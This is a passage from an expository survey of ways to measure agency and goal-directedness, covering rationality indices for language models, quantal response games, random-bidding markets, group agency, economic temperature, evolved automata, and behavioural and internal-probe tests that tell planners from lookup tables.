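Afriat's index can also be computed for language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budget choices about risk, waiting, sharing money and food. GPT-3.5's average scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people doing the same tasks.

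GPT-3.5 was much less consistent when the researchers changed the wording. When they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average score for sharing money fell to 0.698, although the budgets were the same. When they asked the model to pick from a list of 11 options, its score for food fell to 0.780. People's consistency also fell, but by less.

Later models did better. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues found average scores of 0.994 to 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but two much smaller models became less consistent when they had to choose from a list or make all 25 decisions at once. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that models followed the axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering.

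A model can rank options consistently even when the strength of its preferences is unstable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Eleven scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a test for cycles. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no such effect, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

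Buchanan and Foster also estimated how sharply each model's choices respond to differences in value, which is β under another name. They measured every model's utility in the same unit, a percentage point of risk-adjusted expected return. One extra point multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by about 4.4 for Gemma 4 (31B), but by only 1.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B). The shared unit makes the comparison fair, at least for these portfolios and this sampling temperature.

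Consistency in one domain may not extend to another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on choices between moral principles, and only 60% of the sets of choices fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12 sets. Even a model that passed every such test could have terrible goals, as Andrews points out, because consistency does not restrict which outcomes the utility function can rank highly.

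### Estimating β from games

In a game, a player's best choice depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that each player chooses better actions more often and expects the others to do the same. In the usual version, each player's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, where an action's utility is its average payoff given the other players' choice probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for every player at once.

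For example, Ann and Bob each pick left or right. If both pick left, Ann wins $4. If both pick right, she wins $1. If they differ, Bob wins $1. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy, Ann picks left half the time and Bob picks left one time in five. It seems odd that Ann would not favour left, where she could win $4. With β = 1 per dollar, the formula predicts she picks left about 72% of the time and Bob about 39%. As β grows, the prediction approaches the Nash equilibrium.

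Real players in games like this depart systematically from Nash predictions, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) note in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. Researchers estimate β by finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable, and the fit is often good.

If β were a stable trait, an estimate from one game should predict play in another, but the evidence for this is discouraging. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) describes experiments in which a single β could not fit both players of the same game, so the experimenters proposed a separate β for each player. When Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to the model, the estimated degree of risk aversion was stable across games and close to estimates from auctions. But risk aversion is part of the utility function, so this result concerns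 what people want rather than how sharply they pursue it, which is what β describes.

Haile and colleagues also showed that the general form of the model can fit any mixture of choices in any game with finitely many actions, because it treats mistakes as random errors in how players value their options and lets the researcher choose the distribution of those errors. Suppose a player picks the worse of two options 90% of the time, losing $1 each time. The researcher could assume that the player overvalues the worse option by $1.50 nine times in ten and undervalues it by $13.50 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, as the model requires, and fit the behaviour exactly.

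When β is positive, the usual formula always makes the better option more likely. This restriction can be very strong in games with three or more actions, but it may rule out little in some simpler ones. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005), Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept that the model needs restrictions on errors to be testable, and propose a version that restricts behaviour directly. A good fit is therefore evidence about β only if the model could have failed to fit.

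### Traders who bid at random

A market can produce good results even when its traders don't choose well. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Their one rule was that no program could buy an item for more than it was worth to the program or sell it for less than its cost. The markets still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders.

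A small invented market shows how this can happen. One buyer values an item at $10 and another at $4. One seller has a cost of $3 and another $9. The best result is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $3 seller, for a gain of $7. Buyers and sellers meet repeatedly in random pairs. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their value, and each seller asks a random amount between their cost and $12. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

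When the $10 buyer meets the $3 seller, they trade about 27% of the time. The $10 buyer and the $9 seller trade less than 2% of the time when they meet, as do the $4 buyer and the $3 seller. The best trade therefore usually happens first, and traders get about 93% of the possible gains on average. If everyone can bid or ask anything from $0 to $12, both items are eventually sold, for a total gain of $2, or 29% of the maximum.

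A measure based only on outcomes would give such a market a high score. With ten buyers and ten sellers of one item each, the ten items could end up with 184,756 different sets of owners. If the market reaches the single best of these allocations, its optimisation power under Yudkowsky's formula is about 17.5 bits.

Afriat's index can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random, and 99.9% contradicted themselves. But a large crowd of such shoppers spends, on average, half its money on each good, so the crowd as a whole would score close to 1, just like the one-line program.

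The random traders have no skill, but the market is harder to judge. If the buyers' values change, the market usually reaches the new best allocation, so its success is not limited to one lucky outcome. It seems fair to call the market goal-directed towards gains from trade, but much less plausible to call it an agent. Its success depends on a rule that the experimenters imposed, and nothing in the market would restore that rule if they removed it. The market therefore fails Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria for much the same reason as the thermostat.

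An experimenter can separate the contributions of traders and rules by replacing one while keeping the other, just as AI researchers can with models and scaffolds. Gode and Sunder's results suggest that the rules contribute more than the traders in this kind of auction.

### When a group is an agent

A firm also coordinates many people, but it can notice and correct its own contradictions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can make a well-organised group an agent in its own right. They require an agent to have beliefs about the world, goals, and the ability to act on both.

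Their case starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three directors agree that their firm should expand if demand will rise and the bank will lend, and not otherwise:

| | Will demand rise? | Will the bank lend? | Expand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for expanding and rejects the expansion. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question the same way.

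To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of these conditions. The board could vote only on demand and the loan, and use those results to decide whether to expand. The firm would then expand even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that we can't work out a group's attitudes by polling its members on each question separately. They don't suggest that the group has a mind beyond its members and their organisation.

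This is a good reason to treat some firms as agents when we predict what they will do. It doesn't settle whether firms meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, because keeping beliefs consistent is different from keeping oneself in existence. It also doesn't measure how much agency a firm has. Afriat's index could measure how consistent a firm's decisions are, but a high score wouldn't prove that anyone had organised them, as the crowd of random shoppers shows. An observer would also have to check whether the firm detects and corrects contradictions.

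### The temperature of an economy

Some physicists have defined temperatures for whole economies. In *Statistical mechanics of money* (2000), Drăgulescu and Yakovenko modeled people who meet at random and pay each other, without going into debt or creating new money. Over time, the share of people with an amount of money m becomes proportional to exp(−m/T), as with energy in a gas. The temperature, T, is the average money per person. If T is $100, about 5% of people have more than $300.

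This temperature doesn't measure whether anyone is pursuing a goal, since the people in the model pay each other at random. If a government doubled every bank balance and every price, the temperature would double to $200, but nobody could do anything new.

Matteo Marsili proposed a definition based on choices instead of money:

T = −∂U/∂S

Here U is utility and S is the entropy of the choices. *On the Connection between Temperature and Volatility in Ideal Agent Systems* (Börner, Hoffmann and Stiebel, 2023) quotes Marsili's description of T as "the price of (negative) entropy". If T is $2 per nat, making choices one nat less random is worth $2. T is the same exchange rate as 1/β, so at a higher temperature people choose more randomly for the same stakes.

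This temperature is difficult to measure. Some earlier researchers assumed that a market's temperature was proportional to its volatility, and others assumed it was proportional to the square of volatility. Börner and colleagues derived a more complicated relation for investors who react to news independently of each other.

Börner and Hoffmann (2025), in *Temperature Measurement in Agent Systems*, then tried to measure it outside financial markets. They used results from an experiment in which people judged whether the stripes in a blurry image were close together or far apart. For people who decide independently, and with the value of a correct answer and the price of information both set at $1, their formula becomes

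T = 2B / ln(correct answers / wrong answers)

where B is the strength of the signal, from 0 to 1. They calculated temperatures of 2.71 and 2.75 for two sets of answers, and took this as roughly the single temperature that the theory predicts.

The agreement depends on the signal strengths, which they assumed to be 1.0 and 0.9. If they had assumed 1.0 for both, the temperatures would have been 2.71 and 3.05. They chose 0.9 for the second set partly because people had made proportionally more mistakes in it. But a higher temperature would also cause more mistakes, so the data can't show that the signal was weaker and the temperature the same. De Luc had a similar problem with his thermometers, because he had to assume how heat behaves to check them.

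Even a reliable economic temperature would not measure how much agency people have. A low temperature means people closely follow whatever signal the researcher has chosen, such as good news about a company. An investor who sells because they correctly worked out that the news is false would count as acting against the signal and raise the market's temperature.

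## Whether different measures agree about the same system

If agency is one quantity, different measures should rank the same systems in roughly the same order. Most measures of agency have never been compared this way, because researchers tried them on different systems. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did compare empowerment with how attainable a person's goals were, and found only moderate agreement.

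### Ninety-seven small brains

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) made a much broader comparison, applying more than a dozen measures to one set of simulated creatures. Each creature's brain had up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motors, each either on or off. The wiring and the rule for each unit evolved by mutation and selection over at least 50,000 generations.

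The creatures had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In the easiest version, each symbol always meant the same thing. In the second, the meanings of the two symbols changed at random between trials, so it helped to work out which was which and remember it. The third version had four symbols with changing meanings.

Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each of the three versions, and these produced 50, 31 and 16 creatures, respectively, that completed every path. All 97 would get the same score for completing paths, but their brains were quite different. In some, signals passed between units in one direction only (a feed-forward brain), while in others they also travelled in loops. Both kinds evolved in all three versions.

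| Measure | What it captures | What it mostly followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor–motor information | How much the sensors tell us about the next movement | The task |
| Observed autonomy | Uncertainty about the brain's state that remains once we know the last four sensor readings | The task |
| Causal autonomy | The same, but with the experimenter setting the sensors at random | The task and the individual brain |
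| Integrated information (Φ) | How far the brain constrains itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately | The wiring |
| Internal causation | How far hidden units, rather than sensors, cause each movement | The individual brain |

Observed autonomy was close to 0 bits in the easiest version and about 1 bit in the other two. The extra bit is probably the memory of which symbol means left. Albantakis notes that it might disappear if the calculation included more past readings, since the creature originally got this information from its surroundings.

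Observed autonomy has a correlation of 0.85 with predictive information, which is how much information a brain's present state carries about its next one. Most of this correlation must come from both measures being higher in the tasks that need memory, because observed autonomy hardly varies among creatures with the same task. The correlation is therefore little help in judging which of two creatures with the same task has more autonomy. Other measures agree for mathematical reasons. Predictive information has a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the brain's states, because these brains follow fixed rules without any randomness.

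Measures with less in common often disagreed. Φ is zero for every feed-forward brain, however well it performs. It also had no clear correlation with two measures of how independent a brain's information is from its environment. Internal causation did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. For example, one creature from the easiest version had high internal causation but low causal autonomy and a Φ of zero.

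Even a single formula ranked the three task versions in opposite orders when applied to different data. Albantakis calculated how varied each brain's activity was, first from recordings of the creature at work and then after putting the brain into every possible state with its sensors held fixed. For the easiest version, the environment seems to account for nearly all the variety in the recordings, while brains evolved for the other two could do more than their task required.

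These disagreements don't rule out a single quantity of agency, because the measures may be measuring different things, as a barometer and a thermometer do. Albantakis sorts them into three groups: how far a system determines its own states, how separate it is from its environment, and how far its actions come from within. This grouping fits Potter and Mitchell's view that systems have agency profiles. Albantakis's comparison also leaves out self-maintenance and thermodynamics, and it predates MEG. But anyone using one of these measures as *the* measure of agency would have to explain why the others don't count.

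### Animals, organisations and programs on one scale

A harder test would be to apply one measure to a bacterium, a program and a firm. Some researchers have done part of this. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) applies Φ to a model of the cell cycle, and *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applies predictive information and related measures to programs that learn from rewards. Chen and colleagues applied Afriat's index to both people and GPT-3.5. But none of these studies, or the others described so far, applies one measure unchanged to living, artificial and economic systems.

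Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used people's judgement to compare machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions on the same scales. Four scientists listed 60 entities in all. Five raters ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The instructions explained coherence partly as how well one fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour, which is close to what MEG measures. The raters didn't know the study's hypothesis that smarter entities are less coherent.

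In the average rankings, the smarter one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. This held among living creatures, organisations and models alike. Models were also ranked far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of judged intelligence. If intelligence and coherence were both signs of a single underlying quantity, we would expect them to rise together.

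The raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey agreed fairly well about intelligence but very poorly about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. Comparing different kinds of entity was also awkward. At least one rater judged every organisation more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations are made of humans. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and points out that all the raters had similar backgrounds.

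People may also rate a system as incoherent because they don't understand it. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that we can't interpret. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the survey, one commenter argues that a ball rolling downhill is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy, so we should expect people to rate simple things as highly coherent. The survey therefore shows how a few experts use the word "coherent", and is only indirect evidence of how coherent the entities are.

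No one seems to have repeated the study with new raters. Hägele and colleagues included the old results in their 2026 paper, which *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls "unserious".

Sohl-Dickstein also proposed a more objective measure of incoherence, the share of a scarce resource that an entity uses for things unrelated to its purpose. For an animal, this might be the share of its food energy that doesn't go towards survival or reproduction, and for a firm, the share of its money that doesn't go towards its mission. This could compare animals with firms, but someone would have to decide whether courtship displays and fundraising count as waste. For AI models, Sohl-Dickstein instead suggested measuring how little their performance changes when the task changes slightly, so the proposal doesn't cover animals, firms and AI models with one measure.

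### The planner and the lookup table

Most of the measures that disagreed about Albantakis's creatures depended on what went on inside the creatures. It is an old question whether a measure of agency should. Suppose two programs can each travel from any square of a 40-square grid to any other, and they always make the same moves. One is a planner that works out a route from a map. The other is a lookup table with 1,600 entries, which give the best next move for each pair of start and destination.

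If a planner and a lookup table behave identically, any measure based only on behaviour must give them the same score. This includes MEG, optimisation power and persistence. Many people would still say that only the planner is pursuing a goal. Φ could distinguish some pairs like this, but it would be comparing their wiring. A feed-forward network that planned several moves ahead would score zero, as the table would.

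The difference doesn't matter to someone who only has to predict moves on this grid, but it begins to matter as the task grows. If the programs have to visit ten squares in a given order, there are 40¹⁰ possible lists, and a table with an entry for each list and starting square would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ entries. The planner would need only a few more lines of code. A table could save space by splitting each list into separate trips, but then it would be starting to work like a planner. So in practice, success at a wide enough range of tasks is good evidence that a system isn't a plain table.

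The programs may also behave differently when the world changes. If someone builds a wall across the grid, a planner that notices it can find a way round, while a program that follows the table keeps running into it.

### Whether it would act differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this second difference to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that a method that considers only actual behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues', might wrongly count the rock as an agent.

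They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left becomes the better option, again with a 70% chance. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to learn about the new ice, its choice depended on what the choice would achieve.

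A further step separates ends from means, which MEG can't always do. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, such as by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify every decision and every goal if agents always make the best choice and certain other assumptions hold.

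A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most trained programs, which usually fail once they stop learning, although the training process that produced them passes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This seems true of the lookup table too, because something had to find its 1,600 good moves.

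However, the test detects adaptation, whatever mechanism produces it, so it doesn't quite separate planners from tables. A much larger table could list a move for every possible history, including those in which the ice has changed. It would switch sides as a learning mouse does, and pass. A planner with a map that can't be updated would fail.

The procedure also gives a yes-or-no answer, not an amount, and that answer depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the experimenter leaves out the variable the mouse really wants to affect, the procedure may label one of that variable's causes as the goal. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent, which could be a serious problem for anyone using it to decide whether a firm is one agent or many.

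### What broad competence implies

Another possible difference is that the planner has a map and the table doesn't. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct a model of its world, so this difference is smaller than it looks.

In this method, the experimenter gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. If the agent presses a red button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pulls. If it presses a blue button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The agent can't influence the door, so it can only choose the button with the better odds. A perfect agent presses blue for every *k* up to 29 and red from 30 onwards. The experimenter can infer from this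 switch that the door opens about 30% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n steps. The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the lever, if an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the probabilities inferred from its choices are off by at most 0.07. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.007. If the agent is good only at goals it can achieve with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

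Richens and colleagues also tested this on programs in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every program failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and were more accurate for programs that could handle longer goals.

Since the procedure uses only choices, it works on a lookup table as well as on a planner. A table that met the theorem's conditions would contain an accurate model of its world, spread over its entries. This weakens the intuition that a table contains no knowledge, but it also means that having a world model in this sense can't be what distinguishes a planner from a table. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes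 that the term "world model" is still ambiguous for this sort of reason.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, but only for agents that do more than half as well as the best agent. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would do at least half as well while revealing nothing.

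Cifuentes also found that, after the first choice, an agent can do perfectly on the tasks in the proof by wandering at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually pull the lever enough times. The recovered model is therefore much stronger evidence of knowledge than of steering. Cifuentes suggests that the result might no longer hold if slow successes counted for less.

The accuracy of the recovered model could still be a useful number, since it doesn't depend on any unit of utility. But to measure it, the experimenter has to give the system a long list of goals and watch it pursue them. That is possible with some AI programs, but there is no way to get a bacterium to choose between two sequences of a hundred events.

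### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine a system's internal states directly. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with a definition based on behaviour:

goal-directedness = P(policy | trained for some reward) / P(policy | picked at random)

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A "trained" policy here is one that is nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward. A ratio of 9 means the policy is nine times as likely to arise in the first way as in the second. This ratio resembles Orseau and colleagues' odds of agent against device, but Xu and Rivera estimate it with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

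The test used 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach. These clues make sense, but they show how crude the classifier is. A policy for guarding one square should stay put, and the classifier might label it aimless for doing so.

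Xu and Rivera then studied the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on every word-piece of the solutions to a set of maths problems, and others on only one or ten randomly chosen pieces per solution. They reasoned that rarer feedback is like an occasional reward, which should favour policies that look further ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. It also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of maths problems by whether they had been trained on one, ten or all of the pieces per solution.

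This shows that the training leaves a detectable trace, but it's doubtful that the trace is goal-directedness. All the copies learned to write out solutions to maths problems, and there is no obvious reason for a copy that got less feedback to pursue any goal more strongly. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check against.

Looking for particular contents in a system's internal states may work better than looking for goal-directedness in general. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes, small programs trained to read specific information from a network's activity, to decode GPT-OSS-20B's representation of its grid. The probes could also decode several planned moves before the model had reasoned about its next one. After it had reasoned, its internal states held less information about the grid and more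 about the immediate move. Such evidence could distinguish a planner from a table that stores only next moves.

A probe can also mislead, because it is itself trained. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe detects a world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in both. Researchers may also have to retrain a probe whenever the agent or its environment changes. Probes trained on different systems are therefore different instruments, and they may not share a scale.
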